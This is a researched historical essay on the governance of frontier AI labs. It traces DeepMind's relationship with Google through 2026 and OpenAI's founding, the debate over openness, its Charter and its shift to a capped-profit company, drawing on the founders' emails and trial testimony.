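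As a result, Google let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose in April 2026. Nolan reports that more than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June after months of arguing against the deal internally.

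OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Both sides of the argument can cite Anthropic's refusal. It shows that Google could have refused too, but Anthropic lost military business and the Pentagon still had plenty of other suppliers.

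London staff started a union drive in May 2026, the first formal one at a frontier AI lab. Some were using labour law to seek a formal check on Google's use of their work, something the founders had also spent years seeking. The Pentagon deal was the immediate cause, but Nolan traces the effort back to the removal of the weapons pledge. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service.

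### "Only one actor in this now"

At a London event with Mallaby in April 2026, Hassabis said he had a "gnawing feeling" that building AGI safely mattered much more than the commercial race. He said he would try to do it, but "We're only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese labs. He wanted more international cooperation on safety but admitted that geopolitics made it very hard.

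At the same event, according to Ahmed, Hassabis said he had known that DeepMind would "have the field to ourselves for about four or five years". If he did expect this in 2010, the single-project plan was flawed from the start. Legg's average estimate for AGI was 2028, and that was when having no rival was supposed to matter. A five-year lead would have ended around 2015, more than a decade too early. Hassabis may have thought that DeepMind would keep its lead by hiring the best people, or he may have come up with the number in hindsight.

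His remark accurately describes the industry in 2026. One company's restraint would not stop the others, and a lab that dropped out would lose whatever influence it had. But each of the half-dozen leaders can say the same thing, and if they all act on it, none will slow down. DeepMind also helped create its rivals. When Fortune's interviewer suggested that the sale to Google had helped produce OpenAI, Hassabis called this one of the "butterfly effects" and partly credited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. He thought that match had begun the modern era of AI. OpenAI had launched a few months earlier, so the match could have encouraged its founders but cannot be why they started it.

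The fact that other companies are also developing advanced AI is a reason to doubt that DeepMind could pause alone, but it is a weaker reason for Google to take a particular military contract. Refusing the contract would have lost Google business and angered a government, but it would hardly have removed Google from the frontier of AI development.

Hassabis responded by seeking oversight for the whole industry. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposed a standards body to which frontier labs would show their models up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but passing the body's tests could become compulsory once the tests had proved reliable. The body would be modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under a government regulator, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis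 calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis hoped to have the new body running by the end of the year and said that the heads of the other big labs broadly agreed. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that the labs could coordinate a slowdown if the tests uncovered major risks. In September he supported the wider calls to slow down.

Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) called the idea "certainly politically astute". The proposal avoids the difficulty that sank Project Mario, since Alphabet would give up nothing that its American competitors kept. It would also be a much lighter check, because the nine-member board would have had a say over DeepMind's most powerful systems throughout, while the standards body would see a model in its last month before release, when the company might already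 have been using it internally for some time.

### Who controls DeepMind

Three weeks after that proposal, on 5 August 2026, Google announced that Hassabis would stop running DeepMind and become its chairman. Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and no one took the title of chief executive. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture and help influence what is to come". In the same post, Pichai wrote of the need to "accelerate all this work".

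Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that Pichai had already made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in June 2025. In that job Kavukcuoglu reported directly to Pichai and moved from London to California, though he still answered to Hassabis as DeepMind's chief technology officer. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the August announcement shifted power further toward Google's headquarters. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some employees also saw the lesser title as a sign of the unit's shrinking influence. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

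Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the news did not mean much, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. If that is right, the founders' position looks weaker, because Hassabis would have lost or handed over practical control of the lab before his title changed.

Google's ownership helped DeepMind's research, but the founders never obtained a reliable way to refuse their owner. Google paid for years of work with no obvious product, and DeepMind used that time to build AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. More than three million researchers now use it for free, and Hassabis has credited Google's resources and patience for it. The founders' bargaining position was strongest just before the sale, when Facebook was offering more money, and they used it to win rights over a technology that did not yet exist. Each year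 after the sale, DeepMind needed more of Google's computers and Google had more reason to keep DeepMind.

Leaving Google around 2017 might not have solved the problem. Investors who had put in $5 billion would have wanted something in return, and the computing bill would have kept growing, so DeepMind might only have exchanged one owner for several. The nine-member board could have helped in either case if its members had real power and were willing to use it against the people funding the lab.

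Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, left on the day Hassabis stepped aside. He was starting Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, and said that outside a public company he might make decisions not purely in the firm's financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google is an investor in Discovery Loop and will provide its cloud computing.

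## OpenAI's founding as a counterweight to Google, 2015

Altman proposed the lab that became OpenAI in a short email to Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. According to Internal Tech Emails, he had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had decided that it almost certainly wasn't. If AI was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and guessed that many of the fifty or so best researchers would join. He suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology on the world's behalf, while the staff earned start-up-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

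Musk had already heard the Manhattan Project comparison from Hassabis, who used it when he was raising money for DeepMind. Within about three years, a second founder made the same comparison to Musk, this time in order to beat Hassabis.

In his email, Altman asked whether anyone could stop AI, decided that no one could, and went straight on to who should build it. He did not ask whether anyone could slow it down, which is easier than stopping it and would have been a reason not to start another lab. He also gave no reason to think the new lab would be safer than Google. The word "safe" does not appear in the email, and the closest thing to a precaution was a promise to obey and support regulation. He argued for the lab on the basis of who would own the results. Nonprofit ownership is a fair reason to trust a lab's motives, but it does not make dangerous engineering mistakes less likely.

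Altman's short note to Musk left out the premises that are hardest to defend, and his longer emails that year supplied only some of them. Short notes usually omit parts of an argument, and Musk already believed that AI was dangerous.

### What was wrong with Google

Altman did not explain his objection to Google, perhaps because Musk already had his own. Testifying in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI to his quarrel with Larry Page. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine so long as the AI survived. Musk called this insane, and Page called him a "speciesist". Musk told the court he had then looked for the opposite of Google, which he took to be an open-source nonprofit. Fortune (2026) remarked that he had traced the entire story of OpenAI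 to a single insult.

The insult came late at night at a party, during an argument that the LessWrong *Book review* calls "inebriated". Page ran Google, so someone who took his remark literally had good reason to be alarmed, even though people say things at parties that they would not act on and Google had agreed to an ethics board for DeepMind when it bought the company.

Closer to OpenAI's founding, Musk gave a different explanation that did not mention Page. In April 2016, a reporter asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears about AI "hysterical". Musk wrote to an aide that it was wise to be cautious and to make sure no one company or person controlled AI. "That is why we created OpenAI," he added, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong.

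Musk's worry about control centred on Hassabis. In November 2015 he suggested calling the new lab "Freemind", to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. The following February he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier he had estimated that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever replied that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the field lacked key ideas.

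Brockman testified that Musk had been "fixated" on Hassabis. AIChief reports that the first question Brockman remembered Musk asking, at a dinner about AI with Altman, was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Musk also told people that Hassabis was an evil genius and, according to Mallaby, cited as evidence that Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

In these messages, Musk feared that Hassabis would succeed and that one group would then control the result. He did not accuse Hassabis of being careless. He complained that Page did not mind if AI replaced people. A second lab is an obvious remedy if the danger is that one man will control AGI, but if the danger is a machine that nobody can control, it adds another place where the accident could happen and gives everyone a reason to hurry. OpenAI's founders had both fears, but their plan was a much better answer to the first.

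Musk's description of DeepMind was unkind, but it had some basis. Hassabis did want one team to build AGI without a serious rival, which people outside that team might well find frightening. But Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014, which would also have put one man in charge of it. Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter about the rejection a year later. Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher who reported to Hassabis at the time, called most of the emails' claims about the company "absolute rubbish". "We were simply scientists," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). By then he worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, so he had little to gain by defending his old employer.

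Musk's later conduct also weakens his account of his principles. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it, then acknowledged that his own company, xAI, was for-profit. He may have believed this in 2015 and stopped practising it by 2023, but the jury that heard him in 2026 had reason to wonder whether he ever believed it.

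### Hassabis's complaint

Hassabis believed that Musk and Reid Hoffman had betrayed him. In a passage quoted in the *Book review*, Mallaby writes that DeepMind had invited both men in good faith to its oversight board's meeting at SpaceX in August 2015. They listened to its plans, "then used what they had heard to double-cross him". Mallaby compares OpenAI's founding to the biblical Fall for people who had hoped that a single careful team would build AGI.

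The dates support half of this complaint. Altman's May email predates the August meeting, so the meeting did not give rise to OpenAI. But the timing makes Musk's conduct look worse, because he hosted the meeting to oversee DeepMind after agreeing in June to a detailed plan for a competitor.

The claim that the two men used what they had heard has less support. The published emails from that autumn are about money, governance and hiring, and none appears to draw on DeepMind's plans, though Musk could have learned something useful at the meeting without writing it down. De Freitas made the charge more broadly, saying that DeepMind had opened its labs to these people, "especially Elon, and they abused our openness".

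DeepMind reportedly fought back by trying to keep its researchers from joining the new lab. On 11 December, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering" recruits at the year's main AI conference. This was hearsay, passed on in a hurry by a rival. If it was accurate, the DeepMind leader who had wanted one team and no race was bidding for researchers before OpenAI's public announcement.

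### Five trustees, a second key and a billion dollars

In an email of 24 June, Altman set out the plan that Musk accepted. The lab would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", because Altman thought the safest future was one in which many people shared the power of AI. This time he also wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". A team of seven to ten would start in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

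Some of Altman's plan was well designed. The researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, which could make them rich without giving them a reason to rush out a particular invention. The person running the team would probably not sit on the governing group, so the researchers would answer to people outside the team. But nobody would oversee the governing group itself. Altman wanted to spread AI's power widely, yet his plan gave the final say to five wealthy men from the technology business. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

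The two had also discussed a public letter calling for AI regulation. Altman suggested getting the lab under way first and then releasing the letter with a message about the constraints the world needed, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*. He suspected that more people would support it then. He may have been right, since people take a call for limits more seriously when it comes from someone the limits would bind.

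The oversight plan became weaker as the launch approached. In October Altman proposed a Safety Board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, with himself and Musk as its first members and perhaps three others later. At first, then, the founders would have been checking their own decisions. Musk called governance "critical" and said he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. By 20 November Altman had dropped the separate board. Instead, the lab's ordinary directors would have to approve the release of any technology that might threaten humanity's safety, and this rule would be written into the bylaws and the researchers' contracts. The first directors would be Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would then elect two outsiders. Sutskever was about to become research director, so the people building the technology would no longer answer to a separate group.

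All these versions were about releasing technology. None required anyone's permission to build a dangerous system, even though the founders expected AI to surpass human intelligence and might not have been able to contain what they built.

Musk chose the funding figure with Google in mind. On 22 November he told Brockman that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not. The following February Altman asked him for $20 million a year for three years, according to The Tech Emails Files. Musk's original complaint put his total donations at about $44 million, while the figure reported at the trial was $38 million. Either sum is less than 5% of the announced $1 billion. The founders had warned in their launch post that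 they expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years.

### What the public heard

In *Introducing OpenAI*, Brockman and Sutskever (2015) announced a nonprofit that would advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money. The nonprofit would share any patents with the world, collaborate freely with other institutions and encourage its researchers to publish. They wrote that human-level AI could do society enormous good or damage, and that when it came within reach it would be important to have "a leading research institution" willing to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

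The post does not mention Google or DeepMind. It also omits Altman's June mission of building the first general AI, and only the word "leading" still suggests a race. Brockman had planned this tone. In November he told Musk that he wanted to enter the field as a neutral group and make the conversation about humanity winning, whichever company did the work. He thought this was the best way to become a leading institution. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

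On launch day the founders were less neutral in private. Altman told Musk the staff were joking that DeepMind's offers unfortunately did not have "do the right thing" on their side. Musk congratulated the team that afternoon and said they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well", but had "right on our side".

OpenAI made little secret of its opposition to Google. In a launch-day interview with the journalist Steven Levy, part of which appears in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Altman said that OpenAI could pursue what was best for humanity because it was not a for-profit company "like a Google", and that everyone would be able to use its AI instead of "just Google". Only the private emails show that Altman's argument started from beating Google, and that the nonprofit came afterwards as the means.

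In their drafts of the post's opening, Musk and Altman each wrote on 8 December that the pay would be "low compared to what others will offer". The published version calls the work "difficult" and doesn't mention pay. By then Altman was asking Musk to let him raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year to hold off DeepMind, and the day after the launch the founders raised each $175,000 salary by $100,000. Musk may have seen the mission as recruiting material, but some staff still took large pay cuts for it. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

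Neither draft limited how widely OpenAI would spread its technology, but the published version promised to distribute AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the sentence in that form the next day. The copy on OpenAI's website (2015) no longer includes "safely". Someone may have cut the word just to fix an awkward phrase, but it was the post's only hint that openness might need limits.

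Fan (2015), a sympathetic interviewer, described the launch as placing OpenAI on "sky-high moral grounds". Patrick Lin, a philosopher who studies the ethics of AI, asked who would get to define a good outcome for all, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015). Altman had answered this question in June by naming five people, though Lin could not have known this.

### "Should AI Be Open?"

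Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published the first serious objection to OpenAI six days after its launch. Levy had asked what would happen if "Dr. Evil" used OpenAI's technology, and Altman had answered that many AIs in many hands would stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander replied that the founders were worrying about the wrong danger, because if anyone could control the first superintelligent AI, even Dr. Evil, humanity would be doing better than it had any right to expect.

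He proposed thinking about two other characters, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy the human race, and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr. Amoral wins if they are otherwise evenly matched. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers understand the danger and join him. But if he publishes his discoveries as he goes along, Dr. Amoral, or anyone else as careless, can download them, skip the testing and switch the machine on first.

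The argument relies on two assumptions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from feeble to vastly superhuman so quickly that people have no time to adjust. Alexander's example was a program about as clever as a cow on 1 January that has solved a great mathematical problem by 1 February. The second is that such a system is difficult to control, because a design that is safe at a cow's level may not stay safe as it grows. Alexander accepted that if progress is slow and control is easy, many people end up with AIs of similar strength, and OpenAI's approach makes sense.

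So the founders were trading the risk of a monopoly on AI against the risk of extinction, and Alexander thought they had badly misjudged how the two compared. Governments can break up a monopoly, and he would rather have Larry Page rule the world than see everyone dead. Suppose that extinction is a hundred times worse than a monopoly, and that openness causes extinction if Alexander's assumptions hold and prevents a monopoly if they don't. Openness is then worth it only if the chance that he is right is below about 1%. The figures are invented, but OpenAI's founders would have had trouble claiming to be that confident he was wrong, since they had just written that AI's history made it hard to predict.

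Alexander's argument is weakest in assuming that Dr. Amoral has a supercomputer. Bill Hibbard, who had campaigned for openness, replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. If so, a careless person with a copy of the plans could not simply switch it on. Hibbard was more afraid of big secret projects, which could afford the machines. By August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever feared that the data centre they needed would cost more than $100 million. Costs like that would limit the possible Dr. Amorals to large companies and governments, including Google, which could read OpenAI's papers for free.

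### Sutskever's answer

Hassabis raised this objection with Musk on 2 January 2016. He congratulated Musk on a rocket landing, told him that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might even increase the risk to the world, and sent a link to Alexander's post. Musk forwarded the message to his OpenAI colleagues, and Sutskever replied within the hour. The message circulated for years with the sender's name blacked out, until Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprinted it in full.

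Sutskever agreed that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware. He proposed that OpenAI become "less open" as AI got closer. The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

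This deals with the crudest version of Alexander's worry, in which OpenAI posts a finished superintelligence online. Altman had already considered limits on openness, so this was not an excuse Sutskever made up on the spot. In June, Altman had written of an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source, and his November plan would have let the directors block a dangerous release.

It is a weaker answer to the rest of the objection. A lab that plans to stop sharing its research in time has to recognize when to stop, and in a hard takeoff it may get little warning. It also cannot take back what it has already published, and Dr. Amoral, in Alexander's example, needed only the basic principles. Sutskever wanted to stay open in the meantime because it helped with hiring, which has no bearing on whether publishing is safe.

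Closing also brings back the founders' other fear, that one group would hold all the power. Altman and Musk had defended openness as the way to prevent this. If OpenAI kept the science to itself near the end, a small group would control the most powerful AI at the most dangerous moment and promise to share the benefits. Hassabis had wanted something close to that for DeepMind. The remaining difference would be OpenAI's nonprofit status and its directors, so much depended on whether those would last.

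On launch day Altman had told Levy that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone". Three weeks later the founders privately agreed that they would not share everything. They soon began to disclose the change. In March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for a *Wired* fact checker, saying that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI also wrote on an early mission page of its website that it expected to have formal processes for keeping technology private when there were safety concerns. In 2024 OpenAI published Sutskever's email to show that Musk had always understood this. The email weakens Musk's later complaint that OpenAI had betrayed a promise to be open-source.

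Other researchers also debated openness, without resolving the dispute. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the effects of openness depend on what is shared. Sharing safety methods and goals seemed beneficial. But according to the part of his abstract reprinted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), sharing code and science could tighten competition near the end of the AI race and make it more likely that a developer could not win while using any safety method at all. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people working on AI safety disagreed with one another, many because they feared concentrated power as much as Musk did.

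Sutskever's answer also covered only what OpenAI would publish, and a lab can make its rivals hurry without publishing anything. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later essay, argued that however dangerous DeepMind might have been alone, a credible competitor close behind made it more dangerous. Musk had some inkling that good intentions might not be enough. In April 2016 he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to sell OpenAI an early supercomputer, and said the lab's goal was to develop safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". Huang promised to send one of the first.

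## OpenAI's dispute over control, its Charter and its turn to profit, 2016–2026

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 so that no single company would control AGI. By 2017 they had concluded that AGI would need far more computers than donations could buy, so they were negotiating over forming a for-profit company.

Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that big computer clusters mattered less than good ideas. His updates from the summer of 2017, reprinted in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, emphasized hardware much more. In June he reported that the smallest cluster that could compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked to go from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the processors that train AI models, and estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access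 to chips from a start-up called Cerebras. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for AGI.

Musk had begun to doubt the nonprofit even earlier. In December 2016, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast. He wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because the sense of urgency was lower. Musk saw this as a weakness, although it could have been an advantage for a lab that feared a careless race.

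By July 2017, Brockman was reporting that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right form for OpenAI. Brockman said he and Sutskever agreed. They still had to settle who would control the new company.

### "An AGI dictatorship"

Musk wanted control at the start. A draft table of shareholdings from September gave him 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each. He asked to appoint four directors, with the others appointing three in total, and wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected to lose that control quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people, which would leave him with about a quarter of the votes. The Verge reports that in late August Musk's money manager asked whether to keep withholding his usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk said yes.

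Brockman and Sutskever wanted an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would ever have absolute control of AGI. Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk who later joined OpenAI's board, passed this on to him. Musk called it "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email, signed by him and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis would create "an AGI dictatorship" and said they feared it too. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI. But he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the role.

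Musk had apparently told them that their ability to leave would protect them. They disagreed because they thought that once a company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it.

They were nearly as critical of Altman, writing that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", an engineer's term for what a system is trying to minimize. They said his reasons for wanting the title of chief executive kept changing. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked, and how did it connect to his political goals? They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had also influenced their own decisions and had kept them from pushing harder on control.

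The email is unusual because Brockman and Sutskever applied the case against Google to their own side. The founders had opposed Hassabis partly because he might end up with too much power, and the two men saw that replacing him with somebody they admired would not remove that danger. If they were right, a lab needs rules that would still work if its founders' intentions changed, and it cannot justify itself by those good intentions. They didn't say what the rules should be, only that "some other structure" could avoid the problem.

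Musk answered nine minutes later. He called the email "the final straw" and told them to leave or continue as a nonprofit. He would stop funding OpenAI until they had firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" According to Zilis's notes, Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages childish at times, and planned to take ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

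### Certain failure and the moral high ground

The nonprofit still needed money. That winter the founders considered selling a digital currency to the public, an idea that worried some of OpenAI's safety staff. Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy the lab's credibility. On 31 January 2018, after seeing a chart showing that Google had far more research papers than everyone else, he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He said he would reduce his role to almost nothing unless OpenAI changed dramatically and he became much more involved.

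Brockman replied that night with a plan for expansion. Under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool", he wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its duty was to humanity, and should put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI had to make clear that it was not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race.

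This is the plainest private statement by an OpenAI founder that losing could be the right choice. It may have been partly a recruiting device, as the word "tool" suggests. But Brockman was writing to a donor who was complaining that OpenAI was too slow, and promising to put safety ahead of winning was not an obvious way to please him.

The rest of the plan would have made OpenAI a stronger competitor. Brockman wanted custom chips, a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He also believed OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad outline, within three years. If that was right, OpenAI would no longer have to choose between racing and being careful, and it was reasonable to grow as fast as possible in the meantime. Safety was still unsolved when the three years ended in early 2021.

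Musk asked for advice from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher he had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla. Karpathy replied that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete seriously with Google. He added that continuing open research might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance for free and apply it on a much larger scale. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla build self-driving cars, and the sales would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded the reply to Brockman and Sutskever and called it "exactly right", though he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

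Brockman and Sutskever had already given a good reason to refuse the merger when they objected in "Honest Thoughts" to buying Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to maximize shareholder returns and OpenAI had a different mission. The merger would also have put OpenAI inside a listed company run by one man, which was close to what the founders disliked about DeepMind's position at Google.

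They turned Musk down, and he left the board on 20 February 2018. In the December email that dismissed OpenAI's chances, he added that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of Demis. OpenAI blacked out the name when it first published the message, but it appears in the version listed in The Tech Emails Files.

### The Charter and its promise to stop

Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter on 2 April 2018, a week before he planned to publish it. Musk replied, "Sounds fine." In the Charter, OpenAI said that its primary duty was to humanity and that it expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

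The Charter's boldest promise was the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

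OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival shared its values, whether the rival was careful enough and how close the rival was to AGI. No outsider could require OpenAI to act. The Charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements", without saying whether assisting a rival meant sharing research, lending computers or sending staff.

A rival would have had trouble qualifying for the help OpenAI promised in the Charter. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and seven months before the Charter two of them had written that Hassabis might create a dictatorship. Anthropic was a better candidate from 2021 on, but its founders had left OpenAI because they disagreed with how its leaders ran it.

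The trigger also works badly in a close race. Suppose OpenAI and a careful rival each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The rival meets the "typical" condition, but OpenAI can argue that it doesn't have to stop because the rival is not ahead. Yet evenly matched teams are the most likely to cut corners. If the rival were far ahead, OpenAI could easily admit that it had lost, but stopping would remove less of the pressure to cut corners. OpenAI could still do some good by contributing its researchers and computers, which might let the rival spend longer on testing.

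But OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A company that believes this will try hard not to fall clearly behind. If it does, it can decide to catch up instead of helping the leader.

The promise still had some value because it publicly committed OpenAI to the idea that someone else might deserve to win, and staff or directors could have cited it when arguing about whether to keep going. It also brought OpenAI surprisingly close to DeepMind's original plan, since the founders were now promising to join a single team near the end of the race if they trusted it.

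OpenAI had neither used the clause nor clearly dropped it by mid-2026. On 26 April, the day before the trial of Musk's lawsuit opened, Altman published *Our principles* (2026), a new statement of what the company stood for. Euronews noted in *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) that the statement contains nothing about stepping aside for another project. The old Charter, with the clause, was still on the company's website in June. In the new statement, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI was "a much larger force in the world" than a few years earlier and promised to be open about changes to its principles. However, OpenAI does not seem to have explained why the statement left out the promise to step aside.

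By then, people at other labs were describing AGI as near, though Legg's forecast was for "minimal AGI", a less demanding standard than the Charter's, and was not about DeepMind alone. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 to fix its own safeguards, but it did not offer to help a competitor.

### Capped profit and Microsoft's money

Before the Charter came out, Altman was already planning to bring in investors. In March 2018, Zilis told Musk that four or five large corporations were interested in investing and that Altman wanted to cap their returns at 50 times what they put in.

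When OpenAI announced the new company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Somebody who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it needed many billions of dollars for computers and staff and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit. It said it had also considered becoming an ordinary for-profit company but feared this would mean giving up its mission.

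The design included safeguards. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, only a minority of directors could own a stake, and directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first. OpenAI repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a race, even if its investors received nothing.

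The cap was still too high to change how most investors would behave. An investor hoping to make 20 times their money has the same reasons to want quick growth with a 100-times cap as with no cap. The cap would matter mainly if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, as its founders thought it could by building AGI. Employees were also now getting equity, which gave them a personal reason to care about the company's value. The voting rules did not limit the influence of a supplier that OpenAI could not do without.

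That supplier was Microsoft. In 2016 it had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk said the offer made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the promotional terms. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Altman had proposed the lab in order to beat Google, but it had been renting Google's computers.

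Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and much more later. OpenAI argued that without this money it would have fallen behind the frontier and lost its influence. Microsoft owed its shareholders the same duty that had worried Brockman and Sutskever about Tesla, but it had not bought control of OpenAI. Musk thought this difference mattered little. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports that he called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft in his first lawsuit.

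The 2019 announcement also said that OpenAI would create the most value by working only on new technology, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to make money after building safe AGI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A month earlier, Musk had texted Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion. "This is a bait and switch," he wrote. Altman agreed that it "feels bad" but said he had seen no alternative because OpenAI needed so much capital. He pointed out that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it.

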